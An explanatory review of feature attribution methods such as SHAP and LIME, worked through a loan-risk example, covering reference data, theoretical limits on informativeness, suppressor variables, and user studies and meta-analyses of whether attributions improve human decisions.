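# Are feature attributions enough for human decisions, and what context do users need with them?

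## What is a feature attribution, and how would a person use one to decide?

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learning models to make predictions that a person then acts on. For example, a model estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default, and a loan officer decides whether to lend. Many such models combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of internal numbers, so nobody can follow one of their predictions from input to output. The research field of explainable AI tries to help by building methods that produce an explanation to show beside the prediction.

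A feature attribution is one such explanation. It gives each feature a number for how much that feature raised or lowered the model's prediction for one case. Features are the model's inputs, such as an applicant's income, and a case is whatever the prediction is about, such as a loan applicant, a patient or an image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, treats attribution as a narrow part of explanation, which also covers rules, examples of other cases, and counterfactual examples (close cases that the model classifies differently).

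This kind of attribution is a local explanation because it concerns a single prediction. *VARSHAP* (2025) distinguishes it from a global explanation, which describes the model as a whole, usually with one importance score per feature. Developers often average local scores to get global ones. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) reports that experienced developers commonly rely on these averages to see what a model has learned and to communicate it to others, though averaging loses information. Local explanations matter more for a decision about one applicant, since a feature with little influence on average can dominate a single prediction.

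### A loan application

Suppose a bank's model predicts the risk of default, in percent, as

$$\text{risk} = 20 + 0.5\,(D-40) + 4\,(L-1) - (Y-6)$$

where D is the applicant's debt as a percentage of income, L is the number of late payments and Y is the number of years in the present job. Across all applicants the averages are 40, 1 and 6, so someone who is average in every respect gets a risk of 20. The bank normally refuses anyone above 30. An applicant arrives with a debt of 60, three late payments and two years in the job, and the model predicts 42. A real model would be far messier, but here a reader can check every number by hand.

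SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used way to compute feature attributions. Lundberg and Lee built it on the Shapley value in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

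When all three of the applicant's values are hidden, the best available guess is the average, 20. Revealing the debt raises the expected prediction to 30, then revealing the late payments raises it to 38, and revealing the years in the job raises it to 42. These increases of 10, 8 and 4 are the SHAP values.

The order of revealing makes no difference in this model, because each feature has a separate term. In most models it does. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use a toy model with which a moving company hires only applicants who are both male and good lifters. Compare a man who lifts well with an applicant who is neither. If one reveals the sex first, the score stays at 0 until the lifting takes it to 1, so lifting gets all the credit. If one reveals the lifting first, sex gets it all. The Shapley value averages over the two orders and gives each feature a half. In general,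 the attribution for feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of all features, S is the set of features already revealed, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the values of the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The number of possible sets S doubles with each added feature, so software usually samples them.

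Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution meets three conditions at once. The numbers must add up to the prediction. A feature missing from the input must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, its number must not fall. For a linear model with features treated as independent, the formula collapses to weight times distance from the average: 0.5 × (60 − 40) = 10, then 4 × (3 − 1) = 8, then −1 × (2 − 6) = 4. (Their corollary for this case prints the model's intercept, which here would be 2, as the starting value. The parts only reach 42 if one starts from the average prediction, 20.)

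The loan officer's screen would show a predicted risk of 42 against an average of 20, with three bars underneath that split the 22-point difference into 10 points for debt, 8 for late payments and 4 for the short time in the job. Suppose the officer finds out that the late payments were a clerical error and the applicant never missed one. With L = 0, the formula gives 30, which is low enough for a loan. Subtracting the 8 points from 42 would wrongly give 34 and a refusal, because the 8 is measured from the average of one late payment.

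### Why the reference data matter

The officer's mistake comes from forgetting the reference data, the cases against which the method computes an attribution. These are often a sample of the model's training data. The formula uses them in v(S), where the values not yet revealed have to be filled in. The usual approach is to copy those values from reference cases and average the resulting predictions.

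Other reference data give other numbers. Suppose two-thirds of the applicants got their loans, and averaged a debt of 30, no late payments and eight years in the job, while the refused third averaged 60, 3 and 2. The applicant's 42 then splits up in three ways:

| Reference data | Average prediction | Debt | Late payments | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 20 | +10 | +8 | +4 |
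| Accepted applicants | 9 | +15 | +12 | +6 |
| Refused applicants | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows are correct. Comparing this applicant with the refused applicants leaves nothing to explain, because the applicant is exactly average among them. Someone who asks "why did others get a loan when I didn't?" needs the middle row.

Merrick and Taly found the same effect in a model of defaults on Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending site. They took a high-income borrower whom the model scored at 0.28, bad enough for a rejection. The borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00 when measured against all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when measured against accepted applicants. The differences are small, but someone who saw only the zeros would conclude that those features had nothing to do with the rejection. Merrick and Taly advise the person who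 wants the explanation to choose the reference cases deliberately, instead of leaving them as a software setting.

Attributions also vary by chance when the software draws only a small sample of reference cases. Merrick and Taly computed how much the time of day contributed to a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. The 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to 15 with 100 reference cases, and from 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes the general point that repeated runs with different reference data can produce different explanations of the same prediction by the same model.

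When features are correlated, copying hidden values from reference cases can produce an applicant who could hardly exist, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years in the job. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, object that an explanation based on such cases describes the model's behavior on inputs nobody will give it. The alternative is to fill in values that are likely given those already revealed. If heavy borrowers tend to pay late, then revealing a debt of 60 also raises the expected number of late payments, so debt receives some of the attribution that would otherwise go to late payments.

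The second version of SHAP can give importance to a feature the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including both inventors of SHAP, trained a model to predict five-year mortality without body mass index. The second version still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with features the model does use. The researchers recommend the copying version for explaining a particular model, such as a bank's, and the second version for learning about the world, such as which genes affect the response to a drug. The loan example uses the copying version.

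### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the older of the two methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed making many slightly altered copies of the case, running the model on each, and fitting a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. Written out, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

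$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where f is the original model, z is an altered copy, z′ is its simplified description (such as which words of a text remain), π is a weight that shrinks with distance from the case x, and Ω is a penalty on complexity. In practice the penalty is a cap on the number of features that g may use.

A fit of this kind on the raw values of the loan application would recover the slopes 0.5, 4 and −1, because the bank's model is linear. An officer who saw 4 beside late payments and 0.5 beside debt might well decide that late payments were the main problem, whereas SHAP ranks debt first. The two results are consistent because, although one more late payment adds four points of risk and one more percentage point of debt adds only half a point, this applicant's debt is 20 percentage points above average. LIME also has a hidden comparison, in the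 choice of which altered copies count as close. Sarpong and Commey conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and ask researchers to report the assumptions along with the numbers.

### What the explanation is for

An explanation beside a prediction may serve quite different jobs, and one that does well at one of them can be useless for another.

The loan officer decides whether to accept the prediction or override it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor using a model that predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor compares the list with what doctors know about flu. The officer who learns of the clerical error does much the same by using a fact the model lacked. An explanation helps with this decision only if it makes it easier to tell the model's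 right predictions from its wrong ones.

A lender can also use an attribution to tell a refused applicant why they were refused and what to change. This explanation has to be faithful to the model even if the model was wrong about the applicant, because the model caused the refusal. Chen and colleagues tested this use on Lending Club data. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set the top-ranked ones to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with rankings from the copying version. However, no actual applicants took part, and applicants can't quickly change some features, such as years in a job. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) adds that features often depend on one another, so changing one alone may be impossible. An attribution computed as if they were independent is then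 an unreliable guide to action.

Developers and auditors need to find faults in a model, and attributions have helped with this in some experiments. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same pictures, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. In another experiment, crowd workers without such training compared explanations from two text classifiers. Most picked the one that worked better on new web pages, even though it had scored lower on the original test data (88.6% against 94.0%).

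These experiments concern judgments about a whole model. To study the decision to trust or distrust one prediction, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated the users. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy, and a program rejected predictions that relied on them. This is a reasonable test of whether LIME finds the features that matter to the model. It doesn't show whether a doctor or a loan officer would reject the right predictions, since in practice they aren't given a list of the untrustworthy features.

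### How researchers measure success

The most direct measure is decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that turn out right. Haufe and colleagues describe the usual design, which compares people who get the prediction with its explanation, people who get the prediction alone, and people who get no help. The prediction-only group is the most important comparison, because if people with explanations beat those with no help, the prediction alone may account for the improvement. It also makes sense to compare every group with the model acting alone, because if people using the model do worse than the model itself, leaving the decision to the model would give better results.

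Accuracy can hide how people reach their decisions. Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and experimenters can measure it as the share of wrong predictions that people accept. Take 100 past loans with known outcomes, on which the model's yes-or-no advice is right 80 times. One officer follows it every time, gets 80 right and accepts all 20 errors. A second officer overrides 10 of the 20 errors but also 10 of the 80 good recommendations. That officer gets 80 right too, with half the overreliance and some unwarranted distrust in its place. A display that merely makes people more suspicious would reduce overreliance without improving a single decision on balance, so the measure needs the opposite error beside it. (The yes-or-no form is a simplification. A predicted risk of 42% is not wrong because one borrower repays.)

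Tested understanding is a weaker standard. The researcher asks questions with known answers, such as what the model would predict if the applicant's debt fell to 50 (the answer is 37). People can pass such a test and still decide no better, because they can know what the model does without knowing when it fails. Reported satisfaction, measured by how clear, useful or trustworthy people rate the explanation, is weaker still. People may give very high ratings to a confident display of a wrong prediction.

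### The dispute

The inventors of both methods said they would help with the decision itself. Lundberg and Lee wrote that correctly interpreting a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust", and Ribeiro and colleagues that with LIME's list of symptoms a doctor "can make an informed decision about whether to trust the model's prediction". The opposing claim is that users also need context, mainly how well the case fits the training distribution and how the model performed on similar training cases. These correspond to two criteria in Schulam and Saria's *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (2019). Under the density criterion, a prediction is reliable if the training data contain similar cases, and under the local fit criterion, it is reliable if the model made small errors on them. The officer's +10, +8 and +4 would be the same whether the bank had lent to five hundred such applicants or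 to none. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) objects that feature attribution leaves out the training data, "a key basis for model outputs", and Yuan and Bertini, in *Context Sight*, built a visual tool that shows a case alongside its neighbours and counterfactual examples. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) challenges the promise on different grounds, proving that for some questions a broad class of attributions can do no better than guessing. *Local-diagnostics Plots*, a chapter of an online textbook, more mildly advises checking how the model performs on similar cases before an important decision, since a model built on loans for spring holidays may do badly on autumn loans for Christmas gifts.

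## What does a correct attribution leave unsaid?

Suppose the bank's software computes the SHAP values exactly, using sensible reference cases. The loan officer sees +10 for debt, +8 for late payments and +4 for the short time in the job. Several researchers have argued, with proofs and small constructed examples, that even correct values like these leave out much of what a person needs to judge the prediction. Some of their arguments are reasons to show the officer more context, and others are reasons to replace the model with a simpler one.

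### Whether the model is right

The Shapley formula uses the model, the applicant's feature values and the feature values of the reference cases. It doesn't use outcomes, such as whether past borrowers repaid. If every repayment in the bank's records became a default and every default a repayment, but the model stayed the same, the attribution would still be +10, +8 and +4, even though a model that had ranked borrowers well would now rank them backwards. LIME doesn't use outcomes either, since it fits its simple model to the original model's predictions.

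Past outcomes shaped the model during training, but an attribution takes the finished model as given. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes reliability, a match between predictions and outcomes, from faithfulness, a match between the explanation and the model. A correct attribution is faithful, but it doesn't show the officer whether the model is reliable. Oh adds that even reliability and faithfulness together don't show that the model works the way the world does.

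Researchers can build outcomes into an attribution. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the effect. LIME and the usual forms of SHAP measure the prediction. A variant called LossSHAP measures the prediction's error, so a feature gets credit for making the prediction more accurate. The officer could see LossSHAP values only for past borrowers, because calculating the error requires the true outcome and nobody knows yet whether the new applicant will repay.

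The definitions of SHAP and LIME don't provide a way around this argument. The argument supports the local fit criterion, because the attribution doesn't include the model's errors on past cases. A simpler model wouldn't supply that information, since the officer could understand a three-term formula completely and still not know how often it fails. But the argument covers only what the attribution itself contains. The doctor in Ribeiro and colleagues' flu example also has medical knowledge, and using it with the list of symptoms might expose an error that the list alone could not.

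### How many similar cases there were

In a linear model like the bank's, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so Lundberg and Lee's formula uses only the averages from the data. Chen and colleagues point out that this holds for the copying version even when features are correlated.

Two banks could use the same loan formula and each have records of 1,000 past borrowers. An applicant has a debt of 60, three late payments and two years in the job. Bank A has had 300 borrowers like this, and Bank B has had two. The other borrowers differ enough between the banks that the overall averages are the same, with a debt of 40, one late payment and six years in the job. Because the formula and the averages match, both loan officers see a risk of 42 split into +10, +8 and +4. But Bank A has records of whether 300 similar people repaid, while Bank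 B has so few that its prediction rests mostly on the assumption that risk keeps rising in a straight line.

Each bar grows with the applicant's distance from the average on that feature. At Bank A, the applicant is far from the average on all three features, but so are three in ten borrowers. An officer who took the long bars as a warning that this applicant is unusual would be mistaken.

With a more complicated model, SHAP uses more of the data. The version that fills in likely values also accounts for correlations. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature averages zero and equals 1 in the case being explained. If the features are independent, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, the attributions become 1, 2.4 and 2.6, because each of those two features carries some information about the other. But the calculation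 needs only the averages and correlations, so two datasets that share them give the same attributions, even if one has hundreds of cases like this one and the other has hardly any.

The two-bank example is the best theoretical case for showing users how well an applicant fits the training distribution. Simplifying the model would again not help, because it is already about as simple as a model can be. The example doesn't prove that Bank B's prediction is worse, though. If risk rises in a straight line, the formula will be right even for applicants unlike those in the bank's training data. Whether errors are larger where data are sparse is an empirical question, and the officer at Bank B can't raise it without knowing that the data are sparse.

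### What the model does nearby

The officer can't rely on the same explanation for another applicant with slightly lower debt, because an explanation at one point doesn't determine how the model behaves nearby. For example, the models x and x + 50x² both predict 0 and have a slope of 1 at x = 0, so an explanation that consists of the slope is the same for both. But at x = 0.1, the first predicts 0.1 and the second predicts 0.6.

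Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) developed this observation into a general theory in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (since retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*). They conjecture that a model must already be simple if it allows useful explanations of this kind for every case. The hard part is defining "useful", and their definition starts from what the person knows beforehand.

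Let F be the set of models that the person considers possible, for example all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. The prediction for the case x₀ rules out some of them, and the explanation E may rule out more:

$$F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in F_{\text{predict}}: E(g,x_0)=E(f,x_0)\}$$

Here f is the actual model and g is any candidate for it. An explanation that rules out no candidates is trivial. For example, "your risk is 42 because the model computed 42" is perfectly faithful to the model but useless, because it only repeats the prediction. Ruling out a few odd candidates isn't very useful either, so Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if the set of remaining candidates is less complex than the original set, as measured by Rademacher complexity.

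To compute the Rademacher complexity of a set of models, draw n cases at random and flip a coin for each to label it +1 or −1. Then find the model in the set whose predictions match the coin flips best, and average the quality of the match over many draws:

$$R_n(F)=E_{x}\,E_{\sigma}\,\sup_{g\in F}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i)$$

The σ's are the coin flips, and "sup" means taking the best match in the set. If predictions lie between −1 and 1, a set flexible enough to match any labels scores 1. A set with a single model scores 0, because random coin flips agree with a fixed model as often as they disagree. This score measures how much freedom the candidate models still have.

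Suppose the officer knows that the bank's model is linear in debt, late payments and years in the job. Infinitely many linear formulas fit a prediction of 42. Once the officer also learns that the slopes are 0.5, 4 and −1, only one formula fits, the complexity falls to 0, and the officer can work out the prediction for anybody. An officer who knows the averages can also find the formula from the SHAP values. For example, if a debt 20 above average contributes 10 points, the slope for debt is 0.5.

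#### Complex models

If the officer knows only that the model is a smooth curve, meaning it has a slope everywhere, the slopes at one point are no longer informative. Günther and colleagues prove this by taking whichever curve matches the coin flips best and bending it close to x₀ until it has the required slopes there. The bent section can be so small that it contains none of the random cases, so the curve matches the coin flips as well as before. This works even if the officer knows that the model stays close to a straight line, provided it may have tiny, steep ripples.

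SHAP has the same problem, even though it also uses predictions far from the applicant. Apart from the average prediction, the copying version depends only on predictions for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A decision tree with unlimited levels can put each random case into its own box, too small to contain any such input, and the rest of the tree can still produce the required SHAP values. Counting also shows the problem, because with ten features the SHAP values place only ten constraints on 1,023 unknown average predictions.

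The result extends to generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. SHAP recovers exactly how high each curve is at the applicant's value, relative to the curve's average, which is why it is often considered a success for these models. But if the curves can have any number of steps, that height doesn't determine the rest of the curve.

Günther and colleagues also give an example in which SHAP fails on much simpler models. Two features are always equal in the real data, as they would be if a bank recorded the same debt in two currencies. The copying version of SHAP runs the model on pairs of unequal values, which never occur in that data. Changing the model's output on those pairs can change the SHAP values without changing the prediction for any real applicant. This proof supports Li and Ting's objection to impossible cases, at least for this example.

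None of these proofs relies on bad software or a dishonest bank. They assume that the bank means well and computes every average exactly.

#### How to make explanations informative again

One remedy is to restrict the model. A tree with at most three levels of splits has at most eight end points, each with one prediction. Users who know the prediction for the applicant can work out the tree's average prediction from the SHAP values, which add up to the difference between the two. A tree that has used all eight end points to match the coin flips has none left to adjust its average. Some matches therefore become impossible, and the explanation is informative if there are enough random cases.

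For slopes, the restriction that works is a limit on how steep the model can be and how fast its slopes can change. If the slope in the earlier example can change by at most 1 per unit of x, the prediction at x = 0.1 must be between 0.095 and 0.105. If it can change by up to 100 per unit, the range is −0.4 to 0.6, and the curved model's prediction is at the upper end.

The alternative is to keep the complex model and give an explanation that holds for a whole region. A developer might certify that the slopes change no faster than a stated rate within a certain distance of the applicant. Günther and colleagues show that this makes slopes informative again, provided their steepness is also limited. A rule without exceptions is also informative. In the loan model, everyone with a debt of at least 50, at least two late payments and at most four years in the job has a risk of at least 31, so the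 bank refuses them all. The officer learns something about many applicants from this rule, even if the model is a tree of unlimited depth. For such trees, a rule with even a few exceptions is not informative.

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that LIME and Shapley values for single predictions can miss locally important features, even when they are computed exactly and the features are independent. Its method, R-LOCO, also uses regions. It divides the inputs into regions where similar features matter and computes attributions for each region. This should make explanations more stable, but it doesn't give the kind of guarantee that a rule without exceptions does.

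Only someone with access to the model can guarantee that an explanation holds in its region. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study an auditor who sees only predictions and explanations for a sample of cases. To test whether an explanation holds in its region, the auditor needs several cases from that region. If the region covers a tenth of the cases on each of ten unrelated features, only one case in ten billion falls inside. They conclude that an auditor of complex models needs to see the model or perhaps its training data. Their proof covers LIME but not SHAP, which has no definite region. Günther and colleagues infer that today's explanations of single predictions would hardly be adequate under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which establishes a right to an explanation, unless developers add information about the region where each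 explanation holds.

These theorems support simpler models or guarantees for whole regions, but not showing the officer similar cases. By this definition, the number of similar past applicants is a trivial explanation, because it depends on the data and not on the model. Günther and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual example is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth if the only requirement is that the model classifies it differently. Such a tree can fit one more known point and still match any coin flips. The same reasoning applies to a screen that shows ten neighbours and the model's prediction for each.

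However, it measures only what a person learns about the model. The officer wants to know whether this applicant will repay, and whether there are 300 similar borrowers or only two is relevant to that, even if the officer learns nothing about the formula from it.

### Whether a feature has anything to do with the outcome

Let y be the outcome a model should predict and n some random noise unrelated to it. The model sees two features, x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n. The formula x₁ − x₂ removes the noise and predicts y perfectly. It needs x₂, although x₂ alone carries no information about y. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly identical example.

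If y is 1 and n is 3, then x₁ is 4 and x₂ is 3. With averages of zero, SHAP assigns +4 to x₁ and −3 to x₂, for a prediction of 1. Most of what the user sees is noise that cancels out. The version of SHAP that fills in likely values reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If y and n follow bell curves of equal width, it assigns +1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂.

A suppressor can even get a larger weight than a useful feature. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. The best linear model gives the suppressor a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ relative to the informative feature, where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations in the informative feature and the suppressor. With their example variances of 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.9 would give the suppressor 1.14 times the weight of the only feature related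 to the outcome, with the opposite sign.

Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because blood pressure rises with age, a good model would compare a patient's blood pressure with what is normal at that age, so age would get an attribution. A doctor who knows that age has no bearing on the disease might then reject a correct prediction because the model used age. An auditor could make a similar mistake about a hiring model that puts weight on sex. The weight alone doesn't show whether the model exploits a link between sex and job performance or removes a difference between men's and women's test scores that has nothing to do with performance.

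In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test. Glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes. Under these assumptions, a reading of 135 means a 66% probability of diabetes after a breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrate, but only 0.3% after 100 grams, because the larger breakfast already accounts for the reading. A large breakfast therefore gets a negative attribution, which someone who didn't know how the data came about could take to mean that it protects against diabetes.

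The usual tests of attributions don't catch this. Many researchers check an attribution by removing a feature to see whether the model's performance drops. Removing x₂ does lower performance, because the model can no longer cancel the noise, so the attribution passes. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates two meanings of importance that such tests don't distinguish: influence on the model's decision, and a statistical relation to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues turn the second meaning into a requirement called the statistical association property, which a method meets if a nonzero attribution always indicates that the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. SHAP, LIME, slopes and counterfactual explanations all fail to meet it.

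Judging each feature only by its own association with the outcome overcorrects, because it misses features that matter only in combination. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time at random. Neither switch alone is associated with the alarm, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe therefore keep the combinations of features but treat the other features as if someone had set them by hand. A glucose reading set by hand would carry no information about the patient, so breakfast gets an attribution of zero. However, the method requires a diagram of what causes what, which a bank or hospital rarely has in full.

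Using a simpler model doesn't avoid the problem of suppressors. Even with a formula as simple as x₁ − x₂, anyone who reads the weights as evidence about the outcome will be misled. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing the distribution of its training data or how the data arose. This supports giving users context about how the features are related. The doctor needs to know that blood pressure rises with age, which a count of similar cases wouldn't show. Showing how the model performed on similar patients wouldn't explain the bar for age either, but it could keep the doctor from rejecting a model that is usually right about such patients.

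### Replies from the defence

Real models are not arbitrary curves or trees of unlimited depth, which is a fair objection to the most pessimistic reading of the theorems. Developers limit the depth of their trees and penalise complexity, and Günther and colleagues themselves cite accurate image classifiers whose slopes change slowly. But such restrictions help the officer only if they are known and tight enough. An ensemble of 500 trees with six levels each is equivalent to a single tree with at most 3,000 levels, so the positive theorem for SHAP formally covers it. The proof, though, uses at least 2³⁰⁰⁰ random cases, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The theorem also classifies attributions only as informative or not, so an "informative" one may reduce complexity too little to be useful. Günther and colleagues leave open how much reduction a practical decision would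 require.

The reply to the suppressor examples is that an attribution describes the model and should be judged as a description of the model. Chen and colleagues support this by distinguishing between explaining a model and learning about the world. The model x₁ − x₂ does use x₂, so −3 is correct as an explanation of the model. For learning about the world, they tested the version of SHAP that fills in likely values. In a simulation where 40 out of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, it ranked more of those 40 near the top than the copying version did. However, the simulation computed the response directly from those genes, and the −0.5 for x₂ shows that this version can also credit a feature unrelated to the outcome.

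A more practical defence is that the officer may only need to know where to look, not how the model works. The +8 for late payments is a reason to open the payment record, where the officer would find the clerical error. Even suppressors are worth checking. If a nurse writes down 100 grams of carbohydrate when the patient ate 60, the model's probability of diabetes falls from 66% to 0.3%, so a display that draws attention to the breakfast entry is useful.

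Günther and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They reply that nobody can formally judge an explanation method by looking at explanations one at a time, and that all practical methods test how the model behaves on other inputs anyway. That justifies their choice of measure, but it doesn't show that the officer was wrong to open the payment record.

The defence works best when checking is quick. An officer with two hundred files and time to check twenty has to decide which predictions to doubt. The bars are little help with this, because they can look exactly the same for a correct prediction and a wrong one.

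## Do people decide better with attributions alone, and what else do they ask for?

An attribution might help a loan officer who knows a lot about loans even if it looks the same for right and wrong predictions, because the officer can recheck a prediction when the attribution conflicts with that knowledge. Researchers have tested this by giving some people a prediction with an attribution and others only the prediction. On average, the attribution improves decisions little. In some experiments it helped considerably, mostly when people could visually check what it pointed to.

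### Real explanations against fake ones

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 crowd workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most of them also saw a neural network's prediction, and some saw a saliency map as well, which is an image attribution that colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the prediction.

Chu and colleagues deliberately varied the quality of the maps. Some participants got the network's real maps, which mostly highlighted the eyes, wrinkles and mouth. Others got maps from a second network, which the researchers had spoiled by making the background brightness depend on the person's age. Those maps often highlighted the wall behind the face. Another group got random blobs near the edge of the picture. Everyone who saw a prediction saw one from the same good network, so any difference between these groups had to come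 from the maps.

| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and real map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and map from the spoiled network | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from "Pat", a network with a name and a picture | 8.0 |
| Prediction as a range of ages | 8.0 |

Seeing the network's prediction reduced people's average error by 1.6 years. The real attribution map reduced it by another 0.4 years, which could easily be chance, and calling the network Pat helped just as much. The network alone had an average error of 8.5 years on these photographs.

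Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close a participant's guess came to the network's. If people see a map that highlights the wall and conclude that something is wrong, their guesses should move away from the prediction. The guesses didn't move significantly, even where the prediction was poor. One participant noticed that the network had done badly at finding the face, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". A moderate effect is still possible, since the confidence interval for the random maps extends to a shift of almost a year and a half.

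One reason for such results may be that people hardly look at the explanations. Participants who saw the real maps spent 5.9 seconds on each photograph, compared with 5.2 seconds for those who saw only the prediction. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised to find that many participants in their online study also spent little time on the explanation and didn't always consider it in detail.

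Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran a similar test with bar charts. They showed 796 crowd workers pairs of models that predict the price of Airbnb listings and asked which would be more accurate. One model in each pair was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The test listings were all from New York, so the New York model was the right answer. Depending on the group, the bars showed SHAP values, the weights of a linear model (ridge or lasso), or random numbers as a "placebo explanation".

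With 19 features in the data, people who saw SHAP values chose the better model 52.6% of the time, and people who saw a placebo of random bars did so 49.5% of the time. With 27 features, the figures were 69.5% and 60.2%. Random bars contain no information about which model is better, so 60.2% is surprisingly far above the 50% expected from guessing. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants ignored their instructions and picked whichever model had the smaller error on the listing they were shown. That shortcut gives the right answer in six of the ten comparisons with 27 features and five of the ten with 19. If they are right, SHAP added about 9 percentage points with 27 features, not the almost 20 suggested by a comparison with guessing.

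On the same larger set, people who saw the weights of the ridge model were right only 46.7% of the time, so people can apparently do worse with an explanation than with a placebo. The comparison is imperfect because those participants also judged different models. Showing more or fewer features made no detectable difference. Like Ribeiro and colleagues' crowd workers, the participants chose between whole models, whereas the loan officer has to judge a single prediction.

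### What the pooled evidence says

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. An effect size here is a difference in performance divided by the standard deviation of performance. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

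People with AI support did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the person or the model was better alone. So if only accuracy mattered, it would usually have been better to leave the decision to one of them. Neither showing people an explanation nor showing them the model's confidence significantly affected either comparison.

Relative skill mattered much more. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one set of experiments. When classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good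 at noticing when the model is wrong. An attribution would have to help less skilled people notice some of those mistakes.

This is indirect evidence about attributions, since the analysis pools all kinds of explanation and compares experiments that also differ in many other ways. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, used 27 articles on classification tasks, with 7,706 participants in all, to compare people who had predictions and explanations with people who had predictions alone. Adding explanations improved performance slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be smaller still. Attributions, counterfactual examples and examples of similar cases didn't differ significantly in their effect.

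Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think the experiments themselves may be at fault. They re-examined the 74 papers and found only ten in which participants were told the right answer after each case. People who got explanations without this feedback fell short of the better of human or AI alone by 0.31. With both, the estimated gain was 0.30, though its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and it is based on only 24 effect sizes. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations.

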